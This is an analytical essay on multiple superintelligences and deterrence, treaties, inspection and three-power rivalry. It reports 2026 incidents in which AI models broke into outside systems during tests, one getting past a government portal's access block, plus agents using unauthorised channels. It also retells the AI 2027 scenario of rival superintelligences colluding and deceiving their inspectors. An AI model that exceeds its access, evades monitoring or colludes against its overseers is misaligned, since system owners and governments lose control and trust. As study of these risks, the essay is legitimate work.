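Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to argue that several superintelligences would be better than one. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of having values that match humanity's. If a single AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. But if many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will share humanity's values, and people could have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

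A handful of superintelligences would provide much less protection than a large number. If each AI independently has a 10% chance of being on humanity's side, the chance that none is on humanity's side is about 0.5% among 50 AIs and 59% among five. But the states here begin with working control of their machines. If each state independently has a 10% chance of losing control, at least three of the five will keep it 99% of the time.

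Superintelligences that obey their owners may not care about humanity in general, but their owners would have a selfish reason to stop an escaped superintelligence. The owners would also have a reason to bargain with it. It might offer State B a way to find State C's submarines in return for safe hardware to run on. Even if B had refused many such offers, it might accept one during a crisis.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that several superintelligences could fight one another for years without a result, and that humanity could become a civilian casualty. If such a conflict were likely enough, gambling once on a single AI might be safer. They tentatively favour having several, but don't estimate how likely a long conflict would be.

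In *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, on the blog Continuations (2025), the venture capitalist Albert Wenger reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Wenger notes that mutual assured destruction became possible only because the Soviet Union got the bomb too, with the help of leaked American secrets. Similarly, a superintelligence that wanted to dominate the world would know that others might destroy it for trying. Wenger expects it to behave like the civilisations in Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* novels, which keep quiet so that stronger ones won't find and attack them. It would gather enough resources to pursue its aims but not enough to attract attention.

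If Wenger is right, deterrence could work on an escaped superintelligence, because it would have plans that others could ruin. This is plausible for a superintelligence that wants something it can pursue quietly for centuries. It is less plausible for one whose chances get worse as its rivals improve, because it has the same reason to attack early as a declining state does. A superintelligence in hiding would also not be contained. It could spend 20 years preparing, and it would be hardest to deter once it was confident of winning. Wenger admits that a group of superintelligences might cooperate against humanity, in which case having more of them would not protect people.

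The disagreement is largely about how many superintelligences have to stay under control. If one escaped system can do irreversible damage before anyone reacts, all of them must stay under control, and having five is much worse than having one. If defenders usually have time to react, a majority may be enough. Byrnes's points make the first case more likely for an AI that is ready to use pandemics as a weapon. But even a very capable AI would start with few resources if it escaped early, when the four states hunting it still owned most of the world's computers and factories.

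### When companies' models entered foreign systems

The nearest thing to evidence comes from companies. In 2026, several AI models broke into outside systems during tests without being told to. Two OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment and entered the internal systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026). Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked several systems. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models entered organisations' real systems during tests that should have kept them out. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt at concealment.

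OpenAI's models also entered the systems of a foreign government. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could look up answers online, including how much the Australian government spent on medicines. When a health statistics portal blocked the model from some of the data on 18 June, the model got into the non-public part of the site. The files there held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and investigators found no sign that the model had seen anyone's personal records. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) lists four bodies whose websites or systems were involved: Services Australia (which runs the portal), a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, Victoria's health department and a national health research institute.

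Neither OpenAI nor Australia noticed at the time. OpenAI discovered the break-in in August, when it reviewed its models' past activity after the Hugging Face incident. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, by emailing a public inbox that receives many hoaxes and that an official checks once a day. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the government wasn't confident it knew what the model had done until OpenAI gave its officials a technical briefing 12 days later.

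Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive and then made the incident public. The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. It also began an inquiry into whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime and why Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help strengthen the country's cyber defences.

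Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, promised to report future breaches immediately, even with incomplete information. Kwon said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025 and would support laws making such reports compulsory. An Anthropic executive told the hearing that Anthropic would have notified the government within days.

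Other countries besides Australia were involved. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Sky TG24's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the agents had tried to get information from governments, universities and public agencies, including the American markets regulator and the US Census Bureau. OpenAI found no unauthorised access at either agency, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI повідомила уряди про злами, які здійснили її ШІ-агенти* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting. The same summary describes agents communicating with one another through channels that OpenAI had not authorised. *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (Hale, 2026) covers an allegation that the agents repeatedly scanned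 a United Nations site over three months.

In the Australian case, OpenAI could have stopped the model at any time if it had known what was happening, so it did not fully lose control. The model was trying to answer the question it had been given, and there is no sign that it tried to survive or gain power. The incident therefore provides very little evidence about whether a superintelligence would try to escape, and even less about whether one could be contained, since nobody had to fight the model.

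An AI can break into a system without its owner or its victim noticing for weeks. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at avoiding notice. If one escaped and doubled its computing power every month, it would have almost seven times as much after 84 days. If it doubled every week, it would have about 4,000 times as much. The known cases are only those that companies found and chose to disclose, so nobody can calculate from them how often such break-ins happen.

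### Whether a state would admit it

OpenAI waited about a month after discovering the Australian break-in before it told a friendly government, and a state would have stronger reasons to keep quiet. If State A admitted losing control of its superintelligence, it would also be admitting that its air defences and nuclear command system might not work. A rival that had long wanted to disarm A might never get a better opportunity.

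Suppose an escaped superintelligence would do 1,000 units of harm to every state if it were not contained. State A thinks it has a 70% chance of containing it alone and a 90% chance with its rivals' help, so help would reduce A's expected harm by 200. If A expects admitting the escape to bring it 250 units of harm, through an attack or humiliating demands, it will stay silent. Its silence also raises the expected harm to each of its four rivals by 200. Overconfidence would make A even less willing to ask for help, because if it believed it had an 85% chance of succeeding alone, help would seem to reduce its expected harm by only 50.

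Governments have often hidden dangerous accidents. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a secret Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet Union announced nothing for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Later that year governments agreed on a treaty that requires them to report nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders, but lets them choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. An escaped superintelligence would be closer to a weapons accident, and unlike radiation it might try to avoid detection.

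States sometimes accept help from rivals. When the Russian submarine Kursk sank in 2000, Russia took four days to accept British and Norwegian offers of help, and all 118 people on board died, though faster help might not have saved them. Five years later, when a small Russian submarine became trapped off Kamchatka, the navy quickly asked for foreign help. A British underwater robot cut it free, and all seven crew members survived. Embarrassment over the Kursk probably made Russia quicker to ask, which is some reason to hope that a minor AI escape would make governments more open about a serious one.

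But the crew of a foreign rescue vessel learns little about a country's nuclear forces. A rival's system might have to search A's military networks to hunt an escaped superintelligence, and the rival could learn enough to plan a disarming first strike. A might therefore prefer to shut down its own networks, even if this left the country without electricity for a month. Retaliatory forces that didn't depend on the superintelligence would also help, because A could then admit the failure without appearing defenceless.

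If state A lost control of its superintelligence, its rivals might notice before A did, or A might deny it. The rivals would then have to choose between attacking machines on A's territory, which A could take for the start of a war, and waiting while the superintelligence grew stronger. They could at least disconnect their networks from A's and search their own computers for copies of the superintelligence without A's permission.

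A state that honestly admits it lost control of its superintelligence might not be believed, because a state that had ordered an attack could also blame its superintelligence. Australia, an American ally, accepted that OpenAI's model had acted on its own. If the model had entered a Chinese military network instead, China would have had much less reason to believe this and no obvious way to check it without seeing OpenAI's internal records.

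## What changes with three or more powers

If only two states owned superintelligences, the victim of an attack would usually know whom to blame. With five, it would have four suspects, and if it went to war with one of them, the other three could wait and take advantage of whoever was left weaker.

The number of pairs of states that could fight also grows faster than the number of states. Two states make one pair, three make three, five make ten and nine make 36. If every pair had an independent 1% chance of going to war in a given decade, the chance of at least one war would be 1% with two states, about 10% with five and 30% with nine. In reality the risk varies greatly between pairs. Few people expect Britain and France to fight, for example, though they are one of the 36 pairs among today's nine nuclear powers.

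### Matching two rivals at once

Three states can have equal forces, but none of them can then match the other two combined. Nor would building more weapons help them all. If the three have forces of *a*, *b* and *c*, the first two can both match their combined rivals only if

*a* ≥ *b* + *c* and *b* ≥ *a* + *c*.

Adding these together gives 0 ≥ 2*c*, so the third state would have to be unarmed.

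The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich applies this to real arsenals in the Hudson Institute's *The New Nuclear Age*. The last treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each 1,550 deployed nuclear weapons. If China had as many, American planners might want 3,100, to match both rivals combined. Russia would probably want the same, and China would not accept falling behind again. If each in turn matched its rivals' current combined total, the United States would build up to 3,100, Russia to 4,650 and China to 7,750. The United States would then be further behind its rivals than when it started.

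Retaliation has a similar problem. In 1964 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that 400 surviving weapons would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. But if China attacked and the United States fired its last 400 weapons in reply, it would have none left to deter Russia. Krepinevich concludes that the United States would need 800 surviving weapons, and arguably an initial arsenal twice as large. NSI's *Tri-polar Deterrence* also highlights the case of a second challenger that acts only after the first has upset the peace. Existing theory can handle two rivals that act as one, or two whose disputes are unrelated.

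Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), think the pressure on the United States to match two rivals comes mostly from which targets it chooses. American policy forbids aiming at cities, so the country needs enough weapons that those surviving an attack could destroy hundreds of hardened military sites. If it instead threatened cities with 100 powerful warheads, an arsenal of 1,000 might be enough to guarantee that 100 survived. Lieber and Press would reserve this threat for deterring the most extreme attacks. Glaser, Acton and Fetter, in *The U.S. Nuclear Arsenal Can Deter Both China and Russia* (2023), also argue that the United States doesn't need a build-up.

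If a state can deter its rivals by having enough weapons that they can't destroy, three superintelligent states wouldn't need equal forces to deter one another. But an alliance between two of them could make the third's weapons easier to find. Suppose the third state has ten submarines, and each of the other two has an independent 60% chance of finding any given one. Each state alone would have a 0.6% chance of finding all ten. If the two shared what their sensors detected, they would have an 84% chance of finding any given submarine and a 17% chance of finding all ten.

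Equal limits would also be hard to negotiate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* reports that the American–Russian nuclear arms treaty expired on 5 February 2026. China has grown its arsenal from about 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600. Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* argues that equal ceilings have no "stable resting point", because Washington can't let Russia and China each match it, and they wouldn't accept a combined total below America's. It recommends that governments share information about their forces and plans instead. The Quincy Institute still favours three-way talks to cap arsenals at equal levels. Brookings' objection would also apply to an equal cap on superintelligence.

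### A duel among three

Game theorists have studied duels among three people. *Quantum two and three person duels*, by Flitney and Abbott, begins with a non-quantum example in which Alice hits her target one time in three, Bob hits two times in three, and Charles never misses. They fire in that order until one is left, and anyone may choose to fire into the air.

Bob and Charles each see the other as the greater danger, so they aim at each other. Alice does best by wasting her first shot. Bob then fires at Charles and hits him two times in three. If he does, Alice has the first shot in a duel with Bob, which she wins 3/7 of the time. If Bob misses, Charles kills him, and Alice has one shot at Charles, with a 1/3 chance of hitting. Her overall chance of survival is

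2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or about 40%.

| Alice's first shot | Alice survives | Bob survives | Charles survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the air | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| At Charles | 31% | 54% | 15% |
| At Bob | 26% | 25% | 48% |

Amengual and Toral explain in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* that when the players in a three-way duel choose their targets well, the best shot can be the least likely to survive, because the other two both aim at him. The state with the strongest superintelligence might be in a similar position, and a weak state might do well to stay out of its rivals' quarrels.

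The result changes again if none of the three ever misses. In a duel between two perfect shots, whoever fires first wins, but with three, whoever fires first kills one opponent and is then killed by the other. If the duel has no last round, nobody wants to fire and all three survive. A third power could therefore keep the peace between two states that would otherwise both be tempted to strike first.

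This peace depends on the rule that each shot hits only one person. In the earlier example of states with 100 missiles each in silos, an attacker with one warhead per missile used up its whole arsenal to destroy half of its rival's missiles, which would leave it defenceless against a third state. With ten warheads per missile, though, it could destroy both rivals' silos with 40 missiles and keep 60. The presence of a third state would also give no protection against a cyberattack that disabled every rival's command system at once.

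Krepinevich doubts that a third power would calm a crisis, even if no state could disarm both of its rivals. A government that expects an attack thinks it must strike first or be struck, and if it is badly damaged, the third state may take advantage.

A third state makes war less likely if it is expected to exploit the attacker, and more likely if it is expected to exploit only the victim. In the earlier example, a state loses 10 if it strikes first and 100 if its enemy does, so it strikes once it thinks an attack is more than 10% likely. If a third state would take another 40 from it in either case, the threshold rises to 50/140, or about 36%. If the third state would take 50, but only from the victim of a first strike, the threshold falls to 10/150, or about 7%.

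### Alliances against the strongest

Self-interest gives the third state some reason to help the victim. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) summarises the political scientist Harrison Wagner's argument that if one of three equally strong states conquers another, it becomes twice as strong as the third. In Wagner's argument, the third state therefore has to intervene, and because all three know this, none of them attacks.

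Unequal states have a similar reason to resist the strongest. In Motin's example, state A has nine units of power, B has six and C has three.

| Who wins | Power afterwards |
|---|---|
| A and B defeat C | A 11, B 7 |
| A and C defeat B | A 13, C 5 |
| B and C defeat A | B 12, C 6 |

C gains more by joining B than by joining A, and ends up facing a slightly weaker rival. But that rival is still twice as strong as C, so C should prefer to keep all three states in existence.

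Motin nevertheless argues that three is the most dangerous number. Each of three states has only one possible ally against a rival, and it can't restore the balance if the other two join forces. Motin studied three cases: Egypt, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire in the third century BC, China's Three Kingdoms in the third century AD, and three Chinese states in the sixth. Over a combined 174 years, there were nine wars that involved most of the great powers and could have destroyed at least one of them. That is one such war every 19 years, compared with one every 35 years in systems with two great powers and one every 39 in systems with more than three.

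The second-strongest state started seven of the nine wars, and the weakest started none. The two weaker states usually opposed the strongest, but this didn't save them in the end. Both Chinese systems ended with one ruler over all three territories, and Rome broke up the Mediterranean system. Four times, when one state seemed about to collapse, the others rushed to seize its land. If a state's superintelligence failed, its rivals might rush to seize its computers in the same way.

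Three ancient cases are weak evidence about states with nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) reviews the debate over whether more great powers mean more war and finds that the evidence for such a link is mostly circumstantial. Kenneth Waltz thought two powers were safest because they had fewer chances to fight or misjudge each other. Dale Copeland argues that great powers are more cautious when there are several of them, because they may lose the wars they start. No system with several comparable great powers has yet existed in the nuclear age. Waltz thought nuclear weapons would restore much of the simplicity of a two-power world. One reason is that a state that can retaliate by itself needs allies less, so it matters less if its rivals combine.

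Allies with superintelligence could help each other in ways that ancient kingdoms could not. B could send C a copy of its best model, and C would catch up as fast as it could find computers to run the model. B might hesitate, because C could later use the same model against it. They might also have little time to decide. In Motin's example, A has nine units of strength, and B and C have nine between them. If A doubled its strength while theirs stayed the same, it would have 18 units to their nine. B and C would have to agree on a response before A finished doubling, whether that took a year or a month.

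### Wars that a third state starts

A state might gain more from a war between its rivals than from attacking either of them. Suppose A has 40% of the world's industrial capacity, B has 35% and C has 25%. If A and B fight and each loses half its capacity, C becomes the strongest, with 40% of what remains. Cold War strategists used the term "catalytic war" for a conflict that a third party sets off between two others.

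C could forge an order, fake a recording of a leader, or disable A's warning satellites and make it look like B's work. But C would take a great risk, because a nuclear war between A and B could ruin its harvests, and A and B might discover the plot. If C would gain 50 from an undetected plot and lose 500 from a detected one, the plot is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below about 9%.

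Attribution, or finding out and being able to show who carried out an attack, matters much more with several powers than with two. Satellites can trace a missile to its launch site, but computer code may carry false clues. Hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that resembled North Korean work. Investigators later blamed Russian military intelligence, and in 2020 the United States charged six of the agency's officers over this and other attacks.

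Suppose investigators name the right state 80% of the time. A victim that always retaliates against the state they name has a one in five chance of attacking an innocent one. If it waits for near certainty, it may never retaliate. But even a modest fear of exposure can deter the attacker. If it would gain 100 from an attack and lose 1,000 if punished, a 10% chance of punishment is enough.

Large attacks are hard to keep secret. If an operation takes 50 steps and each has an independent 5% chance of leaving a clue that identifies the attacker, the chance that at least one does is 92%. An attacker that wants territory has to reveal itself to take it. Attacks that only weaken a rival, such as corrupting its research or spoiling its chips, are the most likely to stay anonymous, and a state could continue them for years.

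Even if everyone knows who the aggressor is, bystanders may not act. When Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the League of Nations investigated and condemned it but imposed no sanctions. After Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, invaded Kuwait in 1990, a large coalition drove it out. When nuclear-armed Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many governments sent Ukraine weapons and imposed sanctions on Russia, but none of them sent its army to fight. Each bystander would also rather leave the job of stopping the aggressor to others. If one of five equal powers conquers another, it has only 40% of their combined power, so the remaining three may think it is safe to wait.

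### If controlled superintelligences keep spreading

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, worries that more and more people will control AIs that can improve themselves, until someone uses one to take over the world. The owner could tell it to hide, build automated factories and keep improving itself until it had a workable plan of attack. If others might find the factories, it could put them underground or far from Earth. It might also trick rivals into a nuclear war. Herd thinks whoever attacks first would probably win, so each owner would have a reason to attack before the others.

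One reader saw a contradiction in this. If the first attack wins, the first owner of a superintelligence could have stopped everyone else from building one. If that owner couldn't, then an attacker couldn't permanently keep others from challenging it either. Herd replied that the first owners might be able to stop everyone else but might put it off because it would be bloody. Weapons also change, so an attack that was hopeless when the first superintelligences appeared might become possible 20 years later, when many more people had one.

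Another reader argued that more nuclear powers should make deterrence stronger, because the others would naturally ally against an aggressor. Such an alliance can deter only if its members can identify the attacker and enough of them survive to punish it. Suppose an attacker has an independent 90% chance of disarming each rival. It faces a 10% chance of retaliation if it has one rival, and a 34% chance that at least one retaliates if it has four. To reduce that 34% to 1%, it would need a 99.7% chance of disarming each rival.

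Superintelligence could undermine both of these conditions. A new weapon might disable all four rivals through the same flaw, leave no sign of who used it, or let its owner keep enough machines out of reach to survive any retaliation. But the attacker would have to hide its preparations from four other superintelligences. If each had an independent 50% chance of discovering a secret factory in time, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. And a government that moved its factories into space would still have cities on Earth, so its rivals could punish it unless it didn't care about its own people.

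That makes Herd's argument more convincing for a world with hundreds of owners than for one with five governments. Suppose each owner has a 0.1% chance per year of being reckless enough to attack. Over 20 years, the chance that at least one attacks is about 10% with five owners and 86% with 100. In a later addition to the post, Herd accepts that a handful of superintelligences under a few governments might be survivable, "but not indefinitely" unless they found ways to cooperate that no human has yet thought of.

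### States without a superintelligence

Most countries will probably not build a superintelligence. During the race to build one, a middle power such as Germany or Brazil may ally itself with a superpower and hope that the superpower wins, a strategy called the "Vassal's Wager". For the wager to succeed, the superpower would have to finish first, keep control of its superintelligence and avoid a major war. If the chances of these were 50%, 80% and 70%, the wager would have a 28% chance of success. Even if it succeeded, the ally could do nothing if the superpower later ignored its borders or laws.

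A middle power would have more influence if several states reached superintelligence. It could threaten to change sides, and its patron might need its minerals, chip factories or military bases. This influence would shrink as machines became able to make everything at home, and it would disappear if one patron defeated the rest.

Allies may also stop trusting their patron's protection. Krepinevich warns that if the United States had to deter both China and Russia, countries such as Japan and South Korea might doubt its promises and build their own nuclear weapons. With superintelligence, a nervous ally might instead steal or demand a copy of its patron's model. Each copy would make its new owner more secure, but it would also increase the number of owners, which worries Herd.

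Middle powers could instead push for shared control of computing power. An international organisation would keep most advanced chips at a few remote sites, develop AI there and let members use it for approved purposes. A large enough minority of members, perhaps 30%, could vote to switch the chips off remotely. As a last resort, a state could bomb the sites without anyone's permission. This would give small countries some power over the most advanced AI, and no single superpower could veto a shutdown. But states that already had superintelligences would have to hand over most of the computers that ran them. If the organisation became strong enough to stop them from taking the computers back, it could itself become a singleton.

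## Agreements that superintelligences could make and keep

A declining state may attack a rising rival because the rival can't bind itself to be generous later. No court can make a great power keep such a promise. Superintelligence might help if the rising state could entrust the promise to a machine that was certain to carry it out, and let the declining state check the machine.

### Machines whose design a rival can inspect

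Game theorists have a simple model of rivals that can check each other's code before acting. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each side might get 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both attack, while a side that attacks alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Attacking scores higher whatever the other side does. Suppose each side instead hands the decision to a program that can read the other program's code before it chooses. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that both sides can then submit a program that holds back if the other program is identical and otherwise attacks. If one side switched to a program that attacks this one, the other side's program would attack too, and the side that switched would get 1 point instead of 3.

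Real superintelligences would not be identical, and each might consist of trillions of numbers instead of a page of rules. Inspectors would have to establish that the files they examined were the ones in use, that the system would keep its promise in an unforeseen crisis, and that its owner had no other machine or army that could attack instead. Checking the files is the easiest part, because a short digital fingerprint computed from them changes if anyone alters them, but the fingerprint doesn't reveal how the system will behave. Superintelligences might design successors that come with mathematical proofs about their behaviour, but a system proven never to launch a missile could still persuade an officer to launch one.

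Inspection could also help an attacker, because a state that knows exactly how its rival's system makes decisions can look for ways to fool it. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler proposes "structured transparency", in which rivals verify the limits on each other's weapons without learning sensitive details. For example, A and B could write a checking program together, run it inside A's data centre and release only a yes or no result.

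A cheating state would show inspectors an honest system and hide another. Suppose a treaty freezes computing power and inspectors can see 95% of a state's computers. If the hidden 5% doubled every month, it would overtake the rest in a little over four months. Its rival might be less prepared than without inspections, because the inspectors' reports would have reassured it during those months.

### Systems that keep a treaty against orders

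A government could pass an inspection and then retrain its superintelligence. To prevent this, it could put its armed forces and weapons factories under a system that would carry out a treaty even if a later government ordered it not to. The government would then have deliberately given up control of the system over treaty compliance, and might be unable to correct a mistake in the treaty or the system.

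A notice period would make withdrawing from the treaty less dangerous. The government could still withdraw, but the system would immediately inform the rival and keep to the terms for, say, another two years. The notice period only has to be longer than the rival needs to protect itself. The delay would turn a sudden shift in power into a slower one, which is much less likely to cause a war in Powell's model. But nobody can know how long it will take to defend against a weapon that doesn't exist yet.

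Each side would have to verify that the other couldn't retrain, bypass or switch off its own system, and that no important forces remained outside that system's control. Both systems would also have to take effect at the same time. A state that kept a secret override could prepare an attack while its rival was unable to strike first.

The more a state would lose if its rival cheated on a treaty, the more certain it must be that the rival will comply. Suppose a treaty that both sides keep is worth 60 to a state, continued rivalry is worth 40, and being betrayed is worth −1,000. The state should sign only if it thinks the chance of cheating is below about 2%. If it kept enough nuclear forces outside the treaty to raise the value of being betrayed to −20, it could sign at any chance below 25%. Machine-enforced promises would therefore work better as an addition to nuclear deterrence than as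 a replacement for it.

### An enforcer that both sides build

Two rival nations could build one AI system together and have it enforce a division of power between them. It might monitor both countries' laboratories and factories, control some weapons, and act against whichever country exceeded its share of computing power or territory in space.

Both sides would then have to verify every part of the shared system, including the tools used to build it. The computer scientist Ken Thompson explained in 1984 why reading the source code is not enough. A compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run, can secretly add a back door to other programs and to later versions of itself without leaving any sign of it in their source code.

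Random checks would help with the hardware. If A made 100 chips and B picked 99 at random to take apart before installing the last, B would have a 99% chance of catching a single altered chip. But B's engineers would have to recognise the alteration, and if A had a slightly better superintelligence, it might be able to hide the change from them. The reward for cheating would be enormous, because A would secretly control the weapons B relied on for protection.

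### Whether sharing beats winning

Rivals also need a reason to want an agreement. Drexler argues that no state can be confident of winning an AI race, and that a state that expects to lose might take extreme measures. Advanced AI could also produce enormous gains for everyone. Rivals should therefore look for what Drexler calls "paretotopian" arrangements, which benefit all of them without requiring any to sacrifice its core interests.

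Drexler's post gives no payoff numbers, but a simple example illustrates its logic. Suppose two states each produce 50 units today, and superintelligence could raise their combined output to 10,000. Suppose also that each state values every tenfold increase in its output equally, because extra output matters less the more it already has.

| Outcome for one state | Its output | Value compared with today | Its share of power |
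|---|---|---|---|
| Both share the growth | 5,000 | +2 | 50% |
| It wins a race | 10,000 | +2.3 | 100% |
| It loses a race | 5 | −1 | 0% |
| The race ends in disaster | 0.05 | −3 | 0% |

Winning everything is only slightly better than having half, so a state should race only if it is more than 91% sure of winning, even with no risk of disaster. With a 5% risk of disaster, it would have to be 99% sure of winning if disaster is avoided.

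The objection is that power, unlike wealth, is relative. A government that cares only about its share of power should race if it is more than 50% sure of winning, or more than 53% sure if the race carries the same risk of disaster. It might even reject a deal that made it much richer. If two equal states made a deal that left one with 6,000 and the other with 4,000, the second would be 80 times richer but only two-thirds the size of its rival.

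President Trump reasoned about AI in much the same way in September 2026, when he said he would rather not combine American and Chinese efforts because America was far ahead. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Powell argued in 1991 that states worry about a rival's relative gains mainly when the rival could use those gains against them in a war. If defence were strong enough, the state with 4,000 could tolerate a neighbour with 6,000. Drexler proposes that AI should eventually mass-produce defensive weapons, which would make everyone less vulnerable. But states would need to be sure the weapons were only defensive, since a missile shield can also protect an aggressor from retaliation.

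The order in which Drexler expects these technologies to arrive is a bigger problem. Provably secure software would come first, then structured transparency, then enormous productive capacity and the ability to deploy new kinds of systems at scale. Overwhelming defences would come last because they depend on all the others. States could therefore build huge arsenals quickly before they had the defences that would make those arsenals less frightening. Drexler accepts that they might compete first and cooperate later, much as Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a temporary measure on the way to a verifiable arrangement. The case for sharing is strong for governments that mainly want wealth and safety, but it leaves open how they would get safely through the period before strong defences exist.

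### When a treaty becomes a government

Bostrom discusses unification by treaty in *Superintelligence*. Powers that already had advanced AI could use a treaty to avoid wars and arms races, settle space at a sensible pace, test new AI designs without rushing, and postpone other dangerous technologies. The hard part would be making sure everyone complied. Bostrom also warns that a later technological breakthrough could give one power a decisive strategic advantage, so a lasting treaty would have to control research as well as weapons.

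An enforcer able to prevent every such breakthrough might itself be a singleton. If it could overrule every member and no member could leave, the order would be multipolar in name only, even if members kept their own armies and superintelligences.

An order with an enforcer is still multipolar if its members could defeat the enforcer together. Suppose States A and B each have 40 units of force and the enforcer has 20. If A attacks B, B and the enforcer have 60 units between them and can stop A. If the enforcer tries to rule both states, they can resist it with 80. The enforcer can therefore protect either state but can't govern both. An enforcer with 100 units could defeat A and B even if they joined forces.

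The weaker enforcer might not stay weak for long. If A's forces grew by more than half while the others stayed the same size, A could defeat B and the enforcer together. To prevent this, the enforcer would have to grow too or restrict A's growth. It might start by counting missiles, then inspect factories, and then decide which research was too dangerous to allow. Each new power would make the peace more secure, but it would also make the enforcer more like a world government.

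Members' ability to change the rules, or to withdraw after long enough notice, would also matter. In a multipolar order, states that came to regret a treaty could renegotiate it or prepare to live without it, whereas in a singleton they could change it only in ways the enforcer permitted. If an enemy or a hidden flaw corrupted a limited enforcer, states that had kept their own retaliatory forces might still be able to resist. A singleton could protect its citizens' rights, but if those protections failed, no independent power would remain to restore them.

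### Collusion between rival states' machines

Governments would probably need their superintelligences to negotiate and check such complicated agreements. The machines might then make a deal that benefited themselves and harmed their owners.

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, America and China each have a superintelligence that secretly pursues its own aims. The two systems negotiate an end to the arms race and jointly design a successor that is supposed to look after both countries. Inspectors watch as new, tamper-evident chips running the successor replace the old ones. The successor actually serves a compromise between the two systems' own aims, and it eventually kills nearly everyone.

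The inspectors in this scenario confirm that both countries are running the agreed system, but not what the system will do. The two states might feel safe because neither can cheat the other, even though the danger comes from the system itself.

Some features of treaty negotiations would make it easier for the systems to collude. They would need to exchange more technical information than any human could read in full, and they could hide messages in it. They might also be able to inspect each other's code, which would help governments make binding promises but could also help the systems make secret ones. The OpenAI agents that reportedly communicated through unauthorised channels show that developers can miss such contact, though those agents belonged to one company and there is no sign they were plotting against it.

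The main argument that superintelligences would not collude is that two controlled ones would have no reason to betray their owners. If each had an independent 10% chance of secretly having its own aims, the chance that both did would be 1%. Even then, the two might want incompatible things, and each would have to trust the other not to expose it. Drexler argued in 2022 that people can make collusion harder by using many different systems, restricting their communication and having them check one another's work. If ten systems reviewed a treaty and each had an independent 30% chance of reporting a hidden clause, the chance that at least one would report it would be 97%. Ten copies of the same system would provide much less protection, since they might all fail together.

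But a state can be betrayed even if only one of the two superintelligences is disloyal. With the same 10% risk for each, there is a 19% chance that at least one is disloyal. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the American system obeys its owners, but the Chinese one betrays its government in return for resources in space. Governments could reduce this danger by having people and simpler machines check the terms, and by refusing terms they couldn't understand. That would slow negotiations and might rule out some agreements that only a superintelligence could design.

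### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

No government has yet made a machine-enforced commitment of this kind. The American and Chinese governments discussed AI at three summits in 2026, but the Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", so the talks were about existing technology as well as anything more powerful.

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to set up shared guardrails. The Next Web noted that they had signed no framework and had not publicly agreed on what the guardrails would cover.

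The accounts of the September summit in Washington also differed. Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). According to China's summary of the talks, described in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), Xi told Trump the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to adopt the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's use of the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

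The US and Chinese governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a regular dialogue about risks and benefits, but its fact sheet didn't define "incident", as Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Days later, Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

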